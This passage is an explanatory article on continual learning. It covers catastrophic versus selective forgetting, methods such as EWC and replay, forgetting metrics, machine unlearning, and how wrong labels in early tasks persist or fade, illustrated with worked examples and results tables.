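# When forgetting helps: erroneous data in continual learning, and selective versus catastrophic forgetting

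## How a model trained on one task after another keeps or loses what it learned

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Researchers mostly study it with image classifiers, as *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) points out. In a standard exercise, a neural network learns to recognise 100 kinds of object in small colour photographs, ten kinds at a time. When the second group of ten arrives, all or nearly all of the first group's 5,000 training photographs are no longer available. Suppose careless labelling left 1,000 of those 5,000 photographs with the wrong label. The network trains on them anyway, then moves on to the other nine groups.

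Whether the errors survive to the end depends on how the network retains what it learned from the first group. Without safeguards, it retains very little. This is called catastrophic forgetting, the unintended, indiscriminate loss of earlier abilities as a model trains on new data. Most research in continual learning has tried to prevent it.

### Three settings

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, sort continual-learning problems by what the model must work out at test time. Suppose a network learns 100 classes of photographs, ten at a time. In task-incremental learning, it is told which group of ten a photograph comes from, so it only has to choose among those ten classes. In class-incremental learning, it isn't told the group, so it must choose among all 100 and distinguish between classes it never saw together in training. In domain-incremental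 learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, as when a driving system trains first on dry roads and then on snow.

Whether later data can correct the careless labels also depends on the setting. In domain-incremental learning, later data cover the same classes and can contradict an early mistake. In the class-incremental exercise above, groups two to ten contain no photographs of the first ten classes, so they can't correct the first group's labels.

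### Why learning something new damages the old

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its units, and every task uses largely the same ones. Training lowers a loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are, by moving each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), researchers in the 1980s hoped that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed that they do not, so the network forgets old tasks as it learns new ones. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples arrive mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

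The usual explanation for forgetting is conflicting gradients. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If $g_{old}$ and $g_{new}$ are the gradients of the old and new losses, a small gradient step to reduce the new loss, with step size $\eta$, changes the old loss by about $-\eta\, g_{old}\cdot g_{new}$. When the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so the old loss rises.

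That cannot fully explain forgetting, because a network that has finished training on the old task sits near a minimum, where $g_{old}$ is close to zero. Near the minimum, forgetting depends on curvature, which is how steeply the old loss climbs as the weights move away. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that nearly 10% of the weight change from the new task fell on the 0.06% of directions in which the old loss curves most sharply. A random change would put about 0.06% there, and random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. They explain that training on the old task squeezes the weights into a few dominant dimensions, and the new gradients then have to pass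 through the same dimensions. They prove this for a simplified linear network.

Training on group two also pushes down the output layer's scores for the classes of group one. The output layer produces one score per class, and the network converts these scores into probabilities. For any training photograph, the gradient on the score of class $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. While the network trains on group two, $y_k$ is always 0 for the classes of group one, so every step pushes their scores down. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, describe the result as a drift that distorts the boundaries between the older classes.

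### Three ways of keeping old knowledge

**Penalties on changing important weights.** The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A, training on task B minimises

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{A,i})^2$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights and $w_i$ for one of them; $L_B$ is the loss on task B alone; $w_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task A; $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one; and $F_i$ estimates how much weight $i$ matters to task A. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with $F_i$ as the stiffness. The stiffness has to vary from weight to weight. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues made it the same for every weight, in a test on scrambled handwritten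 digits, the network kept much of task A but could not learn task B properly.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A's data imply a probability distribution over the weights, which becomes the starting point for B. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on $w_{A,i}$ and narrower where $F_i$ is larger. $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. In practice, it is the average of the squared gradient on that weight over A's examples.

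*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) identifies a flaw in this estimate. For the output layer, $F_i$ contains the factor $(p_k - y_k)^2$, which vanishes when the network is both confident and right, so EWC gives the least protection to what the network learned best. Flipping the sign of the output scores while computing $F_i$ raised final accuracy from 10.6% to 29.4% on the 100-class exercise with ten equal groups. Liu and Chang worked with standard benchmark labels, but the same factor could also cause problems when labels are wrong. If a photograph is mislabeled and the network has not learned the wrong label, $(p_k - y_k)^2$ is large, so that photograph could strongly influence which weights EWC protects.

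**Replay from a memory buffer.** Replay keeps a small store of past examples, the memory buffer, and mixes them into training on the current task. It is by far the most popular approach for class-incremental learning, according to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026). The loss has two parts:

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\big[\ell(f_w(x), y)\big] + \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim M}\big[\ell(f_w(x), y)\big]$$

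The first term is the average loss $\ell$ between the network's output $f_w(x)$ and the label $y$ over the current task's data $D_t$. The second term is the same average over the buffer $M$, weighted by $\beta$, which is often 1.

Reservoir sampling is a common way to choose which examples go into the buffer, and it doesn't require knowing in advance how much data will come. The first $m$ examples fill the $m$ slots. After that, the $n$-th example enters with probability $m/n$ and overwrites a slot picked at random. An earlier example was in the buffer with probability $m/(n-1)$ and survives this step with probability $(n-1)/n$, so it is also in the buffer with probability $m/n$ afterward. The buffer therefore stays a uniform random sample of all examples seen so far, as *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) describes.

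A uniform sample contains errors in the same proportion as the data it is drawn from. With 1,000 slots, the buffer holds about 200 wrongly labelled photographs after the first group. After the tenth, it still holds about 20 of them, among roughly 100 survivors of the first group. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) pair every ten new examples with ten from the buffer. At that rate, a single pass through 5,000 new photographs replays each stored one about five times. This repetition helped, although Chaudhry and colleagues had feared it would make the network memorise its tiny store and generalise badly. Storing one example per class raised average accuracy by 15 points over EWC on a 20-task version of the exercise. Reservoir sampling worked best except with fewer than about three examples per class, when it tended to drop some early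 classes altogether.

**Reserved parts of the network.** A third family of methods gives each task its own weights, either by training a separate small network per task or by freezing a shared core and adding a module for each task. Later training doesn't change the old weights, so the model keeps everything it learned, including mistakes. However, the model grows with every task, and the right part must be selected for each input. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify this selection as a serious obstacle in class-incremental learning, where the network isn't given the task a photograph belongs to.

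Distillation is related to the penalty methods but constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights. A frozen copy of the old model processes the new task's inputs, and the model in training must keep matching the copy's outputs. A variant stores the old model's outputs alongside the examples in the buffer and trains the new model to match them.

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias ran most of these on the ten-group exercise. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over all ten groups. (The domain-incremental column is artificial here, since it treats the first class of every group as the same answer, and so on.)

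| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Distillation on new inputs | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored examples per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Separate networks | 76.8 | – | – |
| All data at once | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

EWC does well in the first column but very poorly in the last. A network that got 77% on the latest group and zero on the other nine would average 7.7%, which is roughly what happens. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports that penalty methods, which include EWC, shift nearly all output probability to the newest task. Replay does best in every column, but with a large buffer that holds a fifth of all the training data.

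### How researchers measure what was kept

The standard measures all start from one table of accuracies. Write $a_{i,j}$ for accuracy on the test set of task $j$ after training on task $i$. An invented example with three tasks, in per cent:

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 70 | | |
| After task 2 | 76 | 88 | |
| After task 3 | 58 | 80 | 90 |

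Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, $A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$, here (58 + 80 + 90)/3 = 76.

The forgetting measure compares the last row with the best the model ever did on each earlier task:

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

The score on task 1 fell 18 points, from a best of 76 to 58, and the score on task 2 fell 8 points, from a best of 88 to 80. The mean loss is 13 points.

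Backward transfer, which goes back to *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), compares the last row with accuracy just after each task was learned, $\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j})$. Here it is ((58 − 70) + (80 − 88))/2 = −10. A positive value would mean later learning had improved accuracy on the earlier tasks. The two measures differ in size because training on task 2 temporarily raised accuracy on task 1 from 70 to 76.

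None of these metrics captures how accuracy changes while the model is learning a task. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) notes that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply just after a new task begins and then partly recovers, and that tests at the end of each task miss this dip. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) raises the deeper objection that a learner can hold outdated or incorrect beliefs and still perform well.

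Suppose the people who labelled group one's training photographs also labelled its test photographs, and made the same systematic mistakes on a fifth of the test set. A network that had learned both the correct labels and the mistakes perfectly would score 100%. If it later forgot only the mistakes, it would score 80%, and the forgetting measure would record a loss of 20 points. Distinguishing this improvement from damage requires a correctly labelled test set.

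### Kinds of erroneous data

Training data can mislead a model in several ways, and the type of error determines which remedies could work. A noisy label is a wrong label, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

The simplest kind of label noise is symmetric noise, or random flips, in which a photograph of an otter is equally likely to get any of the other nine names in its group. At a noise rate of 40%, six otters in ten still carry the right name and each wrong name has only about 4.4%, so the right name is easy to identify. Asymmetric noise mostly swaps labels between similar classes, such as otters to beavers and oaks to maples. This makes the right name much harder to identify, because at 40% the wrong name is nearly as common, and at 50% the labels no longer distinguish the two animals.

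Other errors depend on the individual example. People mislabel an otter that is blurred or half under water far more often than one clearly visible on a rock. The errors are therefore concentrated in photographs that are hard to classify, so anyone searching for mistakes will have trouble telling a wrong label from a difficult picture.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. For example, every seal in the first group lies on ice, so the network learns to answer "seal" when it detects ice. Checking the labels would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

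Finally, some labels were correct when assigned but have since become wrong. For example, biologists may split a species in two, or a company may change which products it prohibits. Continual learning is especially exposed to this problem because it assumes that time passes between tasks.

### The assumption behind the standard methods

Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi list tolerance of noise among the requirements for a practical continual-learning system, and observe that most models train on curated, cleaned datasets. But the field's usual statement of its goal does not distinguish knowledge from error. Li and colleagues define the goal as finding the weights that minimise the summed loss over every task so far, each measured on that task's own data. If those data label an otter as a beaver, a model that keeps classifying it that way is meeting the goal.

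The standard methods assume that what the model learned is worth keeping. EWC computes its penalties on weight changes from whatever labels task A had, reservoir sampling stores examples without checking them, and a frozen module keeps everything it learned. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note that most earlier surveys implicitly assume forgetting is always harmful. They argue that it can also be useful, for instance when a model discards information that interferes with new learning. The standard methods have no role for such selective forgetting, in which a model loses chosen content and keeps the rest.

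## How selective forgetting differs from catastrophic forgetting

In both selective and catastrophic forgetting, a model loses something it learned, but the two differ in what is lost and in whether anyone chose to remove it.

| | Catastrophic forgetting | Selective forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| What the model loses | Whatever the new training disturbs, useful or not | Chosen content, such as certain classes, examples or wrong labels |
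| Whether anyone chose it | No | Yes |
| Cause | Weight changes made for a new task | A procedure aimed at the chosen content, or ordinary forgetting with everything else protected |
| Usual measure | Fall in accuracy on old tasks | Two scores, one for the chosen content and one for the rest |
| Success | As little forgetting as possible | The chosen content gone and the rest intact |

Selective forgetting can have the same cause as catastrophic forgetting. *Learning with Selective Forgetting* (Shibata, Irie and colleagues, 2021) introduced selective forgetting to continual learning with a method that protects only the classes the model should keep. The model loses the other classes through ordinary catastrophic forgetting as it trains on a new task.

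Shibata and colleagues' results show why selective forgetting needs two scores, one for the classes to be deleted and one for the classes to be kept. They trained networks on 100 classes of photographs in five groups of 20, and marked 30% of the classes for deletion. With no protection against forgetting, accuracy fell by 75 points on the deleted classes but was only 40% on the kept ones. With distillation, accuracy on the kept classes was 79%, but it fell by only 10 points on the deleted ones. The best version of their new method had 75% accuracy on the kept classes and a fall of 84 points on the deleted ones. They combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. It was 52 for the unprotected network, 17 for distillation and 80 for their method.

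### Where the terms come from

An early use of "selective forgetting" in deep learning comes from research on privacy. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) used the term to mean removing what a trained network had learned from a chosen part of its data, without retraining the network from scratch.

Shibata and colleagues were also concerned with privacy. In one of their examples, a face-recognition system at an office entrance no longer needs to recognise staff who have moved to other departments. They assign each old class to a preservation set or a deletion set. The model should give the correct label to a photograph from the preservation set and any wrong label to one from the deletion set. The deleted knowledge was accurate, so the method deliberately makes the model less accurate on those classes.

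Researchers worried about errors used other terms. *Continual Feature Selection* (2022) uses "graceful forgetting" for cases where losing spurious features improves final performance. It also describes spurious features that arise because a continual learner never has all the data at once. For example, stripes reliably identify tigers until zebras appear in the fourth group of data.

*Learning without Prejudices* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms "benign forgetting" and "malignant forgetting". It showed that forgetting is not always bad when the training data contain spurious correlations, and proposed a method to encourage the benign kind and discourage the malignant kind. *BiasPruner* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) took a similar view of forgetting in medical image classification. *ErrorEraser* (2025) applies "intentional forgetting" to errors that come from noisy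 labels. The idea of benign forgetting also extends to wrong labels, where forgetting is benign if it leaves the model more accurate on correctly labelled data, whether or not anyone intended it.

Wang and colleagues divide forgetting more broadly, into harmful and beneficial. They call forgetting harmful when the model loses something people want it to keep. Beneficial forgetting covers reducing overfitting (memorising the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data), discarding biased or irrelevant information, and removing private data. Forgetting a wrong label should make a model more accurate, but forgetting a former employee's face makes it less capable. The survey cites Shibata and colleagues' paper as an approach to overfitting, although it is about privacy. "Selective forgetting" in a title therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the forgotten content was wrong.

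### How machine unlearning relates to both

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if given data had not been in its training set. It is a strict form of selective forgetting, and Golatkar and colleagues give a formal condition for it. Let $D$ be all the training data, $D_f$ the part to forget and $D_r$ the rest. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so it yields a probability distribution over possible weights $w$. A "scrubbing" procedure $S$ then changes the weights of a network trained on $D$. It succeeds if

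$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\;\|\;P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big) = 0$$

where $S_0$ is some procedure that makes no use of $D_f$. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. Someone who inspected the scrubbed weights could then only guess whether the network had ever trained on $D_f$.

Setting every weight to a constant would meet this condition but make the model useless. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise the loss on $D_r$ plus $\lambda$ times the divergence, where $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting matters relative to accuracy. In their tests, they could always make the network forget more, but doing so reduced accuracy. They decide where to disturb the weights using the Fisher information matrix, which EWC uses to decide which weights to protect.

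Catastrophic forgetting does not count as unlearning under this definition because, as Golatkar and colleagues point out, a network can lose accuracy on a task while its weights still contain information about the task's data. Unlearning can, however, cause catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues describe how removing some data can damage performance on the rest, and note that the problem grows with the amount of data removed.

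Correcting errors may not require full erasure. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026) considers AI agents in companies, where old knowledge can become misleading after a system is redesigned or a rule is replaced. It proposes suppressing such knowledge reversibly, and notes that this can't satisfy a requirement to erase data. For a network that mislabels some otters as beavers, suppression would be enough, provided it lasts.

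### Intention and benefit are separate questions

"Selective" describes how the forgotten content was chosen, and "benign" describes the effect on the model. Neither implies the other.

Planned forgetting can do damage. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examines language models that lost unrelated knowledge after unlearning, in some cases until they produced only dots. This typically happens when the unlearning is too strong or lasts too long. The suggested explanation is that unlearning methods penalise the model on whole passages containing the target knowledge. Most words in those passages are unrelated to the target, but they are penalised too, and the model stops responding to the prompt altogether.

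Unplanned forgetting can help. For example, if the network that learned to answer "seal" whenever it detected ice later trains on polar bears on ice, the link between ice and seals may weaken, and the network may then do better on seals lying on a beach. Even in ordinary training on a single dataset, unplanned forgetting can affect mostly errors. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), the researchers randomly changed 20% of the labels in a set of small photographs, and the network forgot the examples with changed labels most often.

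Correcting an error arguably isn't forgetting. Sanati and colleagues argue that a definition of forgetting should exclude justified changes of belief. They define a model as forgetting if its predictions change on average when it trains on its own predictions, which contain no new information. They prove that a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly never forgets in this sense, although it keeps changing its beliefs as evidence comes in. Such a learner could switch from calling an animal a beaver to calling it an otter after receiving better-labelled data, without having forgotten anything.

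In class-incremental learning, the network receives no better-labelled data for the old classes, so any improvement on them has to come from what it had already learned.

### A worked example

Suppose the first task has 1,000 training photographs, of which 200 have the wrong label, and the network memorises all 1,000 labels. It outputs the given label for every photograph, but only 800 of its answers are correct.

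In case A, the network later forgets only the 200 wrong labels and predicts the true ones instead. This could happen if it had learned a general pattern from the 800 correctly labelled photographs and memorised the other 200 as exceptions. Once it forgets the exceptions, it applies the general pattern to those 200 photographs too.

In case B, the network loses a fifth of the correct labels and a fifth of the wrong ones, or 160 and 40 labels respectively. It still predicts the true label for 640 of the correctly labelled photographs. It may also do so for none, some or all of the 40 photographs whose wrong labels it lost, so it is correct on between 640 and 680 photographs in total.

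| Per cent of photographs | Before | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction agrees with the given label (all 1,000) | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Prediction is truly correct (all 1,000) | 80 | 100 | 64–68 |
| Correctly labelled, still right (of 800) | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Mislabelled, still predicts the wrong label given (of 200) | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Mislabelled, predicts the true label (of 200) | 0 | 100 | 0–20 |

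Forgetting is 20 points in both cases when measured against the given labels. Against the true labels, it is −20 points in case A, which is an improvement, and 12 to 16 points in case B.

A little algebra shows why agreement with the given labels can't separate the two. Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise rate, $r$ the share of correctly labelled photographs that the network still gets right, $p$ the share of mislabelled ones for which it still predicts the wrong label given, and $c$ the share of mislabelled ones for which it predicts the true label. Then

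$$\text{agreement} = (1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,p, \qquad \text{true correctness} = (1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,c$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, agreement is 80% in case A ($r = 1$, $p = 0$), in case B ($r = p = 0.8$), and in every mixture of the two, such as $r = 0.9$ and $p = 0.4$.

The example also shows that measured success depends on how success is defined. Suppose the network replaces all 200 wrong labels with other wrong labels. Applied to these photographs, the criterion of Shibata and colleagues would count this as complete success, because the network no longer gives the label marked for deletion, but true correctness is still 80%. After perfect unlearning, the network would treat the 200 photographs as if it had never trained on them. If a network trained only on the other 800 recognises 70% of new photographs, it would get about 140 of the 200 right, and true correctness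 would be about 94%. When the aim is to fix errors, only $c$ measures success on the mislabelled photographs.

### What forgetting metrics hide when labels are wrong

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues introduced the standard forgetting measure in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) and computed it on test photographs the network had not trained on. If the test labels are correct, the measure shows whether the network has become better or worse at recognising new photographs. It doesn't show whether the network still remembers particular wrong labels from training, since memorising the wrong label for one blurred photograph of an otter may have little effect on how the network labels other otters.

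If the test labels are wrong, the type of error matters. Suppose the test set has $K$ classes, random flips have changed a share $\varepsilon$ of its labels, and the network's true accuracy is $a$. When the network is right, its answer matches the test label with probability $1-\varepsilon$. When it is wrong, the two match with probability $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. The expected measured accuracy is therefore

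$$a\,(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}$$

With ten classes and 20% label noise, a true improvement of 10 points appears as 7.8 points. Random errors in the test set therefore shrink the differences between models, but on average don't reverse them unless the noise is extreme. Systematic errors can reverse them, as in the earlier example of a test set that shares the training labels' mistakes.

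A network that learned a task badly can also score well on forgetting, because it has less accuracy to lose. Suppose one network trains on clean labels and another on noisy labels, and both are tested on clean data. On the first task, the clean-label network falls from 80% to 60% and the noisy-label network falls from 50% to 40%. The noisy-label network is less accurate both before and after, yet its forgetting score is 10 points and the other's is 20. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) raises this general objection to the measure and also questions whether zero forgetting is desirable. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) divides each loss by the starting value, but the noisy-label network still looks better in this example, because it lost 20% of its starting accuracy and the clean-label network lost 25%.

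Chaudhry and colleagues (2018) measure both forgetting and intransigence, which is a model's failure to learn new tasks. Intransigence is the accuracy of a reference network trained on all the data so far, minus the continual learner's accuracy on the task it has just learned. If the reference network reaches 85% on the first task, intransigence is 5 points for the first network and 35 for the second, which shows that the second network learned the task poorly to begin with. The reference network must train on correct labels, because training on the same noisy labels would probably lower its accuracy too and narrow the gap.

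*New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) adds that the average forgetting metric does not account for the task getting harder. After the first group of classes, a network chooses among ten, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. After the tenth group, it chooses among 100, and guessing is right 1% of the time. Some of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from the harder task rather than from forgetting.

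### What to report separately for correct and wrong examples

Researchers who add label errors to a clean dataset know which labels they changed, so they can report $r$, $p$ and $c$ separately with little extra work. With real errors, someone would have to relabel a sample of the training data. The figures for $r$ and $p$ should include only examples whose given label the network had learned by the end of the task, since it can't forget a label it never learned. The number of these examples is also worth reporting.

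The difference $r - p$ is a simple measure of selectivity. It compares two groups of photographs at the same moment, so the growing number of classes affects both. It is 100 points in case A and zero in case B, but it is also zero for a network that forgets nothing, so it can't replace $r$ and $p$. Selectivity alone doesn't show a benefit, so $c$ is also needed, along with accuracy on a clean test set just after the task and at the end of training.

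Finer measures could reveal that an error is weakening even while the network still gives the wrong answer. *The Gentle Collapse* proposes tracking where the true label ranks among the network's predictions. For an otter mislabelled as a beaver, it would make sense to track both labels. If "otter" rises from fifth place to second while "beaver" stays first, the network has moved towards the truth, although $p$ and $c$ haven't changed.

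All of these figures describe the network's outputs. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that accuracy at a single point can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge, and that brief training on a few old examples can sometimes restore an ability that seemed lost (spurious forgetting). A wrong label that has disappeared from the outputs might return in the same way.

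## How wrong labels in an early task affect later tasks

Wrong labels in the first task can affect later tasks through the features the network has learned, the penalty that limits changes to its weights, the outputs it copies from an older version of itself, and the memory buffer. Learned features can carry errors forward in any network that keeps training the same weights, but the other three are present only when researchers add them to prevent forgetting.

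### Errors carried by features, penalties and copied outputs

A network starts the second task with the weights it learned in the first. Its early layers already respond to the textures and shapes that helped with the first task, and training on the second task adjusts those layers. Suppose half the cats in the first task are labeled "dog". Features that separate cats from dogs then help with some photographs and hurt with others, so training does little to strengthen them. If the network must later tell lynxes from wolves, it starts with poorer features, even if every label in that task is correct. Later training can repair this if it has enough data and can change the weights enough.

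EWC limits that freedom, and an example with one weight shows by how much. Suppose the right value of the weight is 1.0, but noisy data in the first task left it at 0.6. Clean data in the second task pull it towards 1.0 with strength 1, while the penalty pulls it back towards 0.6 with strength $s$. Training then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1.0)^2+\tfrac{s}{2}(w-0.6)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{1.0+0.6\,s}{1+s}$$

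With a penalty of strength 4, the weight ends at 0.68, and 80% of the original error of 0.4 remains. With a penalty of strength 0.25, it ends at 0.92, and 20% remains.

More clean tasks correct the error only slowly. If each one pulls the weight toward its true value with strength 1, and EWC adds that task's evidence to the penalty, the weight after $n$ clean tasks is $(2.4+n)/(4+n)$. After nine clean tasks it is 0.88, which is further from the true value than the weakly anchored weight was after one clean task.

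The same penalty also protects correct values. If the first task had left the weight at 1.0 and noisy data in the second task pulled it towards 0.6, a penalty of 4 would hold it at 0.92, while a penalty of 0.25 would let it fall to 0.68. A strong penalty therefore helps when the early data are better than the later data and hurts when they are worse.

The example assumes that later data contain evidence about the right value. In class-incremental learning they may not, and then nothing moves the weight towards 1.0.

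Distillation preserves the old model's errors because it trains the new model to match the old model's outputs. Suppose the old model gives a photograph of an otter a 70% probability of being a beaver and 20% of being an otter. The distillation loss then opposes any step towards "otter". If the old model is run only on photographs from the new task, the error carries over only to the extent that those photographs resemble otters and beavers. If the buffer stores the old model's output with the otter photograph, correcting the photograph's label would not be enough, because the stored output would still favour "beaver".

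### Errors stored in the memory buffer

A small buffer can misrepresent a class badly. Suppose 500 slots are shared equally among 100 classes, which gives five photographs per class. With 40% random label noise, two of the five labels are wrong on average. The probability of three or more wrong labels is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.4^k\,0.6^{5-k}=0.230+0.077+0.010\approx 32\%$$

About 32 of the 100 classes would therefore have more wrong labels than right ones, and only about eight would have no errors. With 20 photographs per class, the chance that a class has more wrong labels than right ones falls to about 13%, but the average share of wrong labels is still 40%.

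The type of noise also matters. If three of five stored images labeled "otter" are random errors, they will probably show three different animals, and the two real otters will still be the largest group. If all three show beavers, most of the images the network rehearses as "otter" are beavers.

Replay then repeats these examples many times. If a task has 5,000 new photographs and the network makes 50 passes through them (epochs), it sees each one 50 times, for a total of 250,000 presentations. If each batch contains equal numbers of new and stored images, the 500 stored examples also receive 250,000 presentations, or about 500 each per task.

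A network has ample opportunity to memorise wrong labels in an early task. In *May the Forgetting Be with You*, Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% random label noise. During the second task, they tracked the loss on stored examples from the first. Under ordinary replay, the losses for correct and wrong labels became indistinguishable, which suggests that the network had fitted both equally well.

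Spurious correlations cause a related problem even when every stored label is correct. Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues argue in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* that a small random buffer will consist mostly of examples that fit the correlation, and that replaying them can strengthen it. If 5% of seal photographs show a seal away from ice, there is a 77% chance that five photographs stored at random all show seals on ice, which would leave the buffer with no counterexamples.

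### What happens to plain replay as noise increases

Millunzi and colleagues also measured plain replay on CIFAR-100, the 100-class set used in the ten-group exercise. They added random noise to every task and used a buffer of 2,000 photographs, or 20 per class, so each stored example appears about 125 times per task. Under the same noise, they compared replay with joint training, in which the network trains on all the tasks' data at once. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

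| Noise rate | Joint training | Plain replay | No protection | Replay as a share of joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54.8 | 25.1 | 8.7 | 46 |
| 40% | 38.5 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 38 |
| 60% | 23.4 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 38 |

Each row shows how much accuracy the network loses by learning the tasks in sequence with a small buffer. It doesn't show how much of that loss comes from wrong labels in the buffer, because replay also performs worse than joint training when the data is clean. Measuring that would require a replay run on clean labels in the same set-up, which the comparison doesn't include. The clean-label results of van de Ven and colleagues can't replace that run because they used a different network and a larger buffer.

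How the gap changes with noise is more informative, but it is ambiguous on CIFAR-100. The gap shrinks from 30 to 14 percentage points, but replay accuracy as a share of joint accuracy falls between 20% and 40% noise and then stays level.

A second dataset gives clearer evidence that noise hurts replay more than joint training. Millunzi and colleagues trained a network to recognise 60 actions from recordings of body movements, in six tasks with a buffer of 500 examples. When label noise rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 63.0% with joint training, but from 30.0% to 16.0% with replay. Joint training had thousands of correct examples to outweigh the wrong ones, whereas the buffer held about eight examples per action. But noise affected every task, so part of replay's decline could come from learning each new task badly rather than from errors stored in the buffer.

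On CIFAR-100, both replay and joint training did better when labels were swapped between similar classes than when they were flipped at random. With swaps, replay reached 29.4% accuracy at 20% noise and 18.9% at 40%. One possible reason is that the network can still learn something about small brown mammals from a beaver labelled as an otter.

A larger buffer would reduce the role of luck, but even storing all past data does not guarantee retention. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analyse a simple network that replays all past data. In their model, each input contains a signal that indicates the class and noise that is irrelevant to it, and all labels are correct. They prove that the network can still forget an early task if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the early task's signal. They also prove that a network that failed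 to learn an early task can come to classify it correctly if later tasks share enough of its signal.

### An experiment with errors in the first task only

*ErrorEraser* isolates the effect of early errors in an experiment on CIFAR-10. It compares networks whose first task had wrong labels with networks whose first task had clean ones, and all later tasks are clean. The experiment covers EWC, DER++ (which replays stored examples with both their labels and the old model's outputs), and HAT (which learns a mask that reserves some of the network's units for each task).

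When the first task contained wrong labels, accuracy on that task fell faster and further during later training. The network also learned the new tasks less well, although their labels were correct. The paper plots these results as curves without printed values, so the size of the effects is hard to judge.

It explains them with attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. In the examples shown, networks trained on clean data mostly focused on animals' faces. Networks with a noisy first task focused more on bodies or backgrounds, and after the second task, the areas they focused on in first-task images shifted and narrowed.

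The maps are much weaker evidence than the accuracy curves. They cover only a handful of images, which may not be typical, and they show where a network is sensitive but not which feature it uses there or why. A bird's body may also identify it as well as its face does. The maps are consistent with wrong labels damaging features, but they can't establish that this damage caused the loss of accuracy. A better test would be to freeze the features after the first task, train only a new output layer on clean data, and compare the network's accuracy with that of one whose first task was clean.

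*ErrorEraser* gives numerical values for other runs, where the noise is in "specific tasks" rather than only in the first. In these runs, labels are swapped between similar classes, such as cats labelled as dogs. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, with forgetting in points in brackets.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 74.9 (14.5) | 73.5 (17.4) | 71.7 (16.2) | 69.5 (12.1) |
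| DER++ | 80.2 (10.4) | 79.8 (10.2) | 73.8 (9.8) | 68.4 (25.9) |
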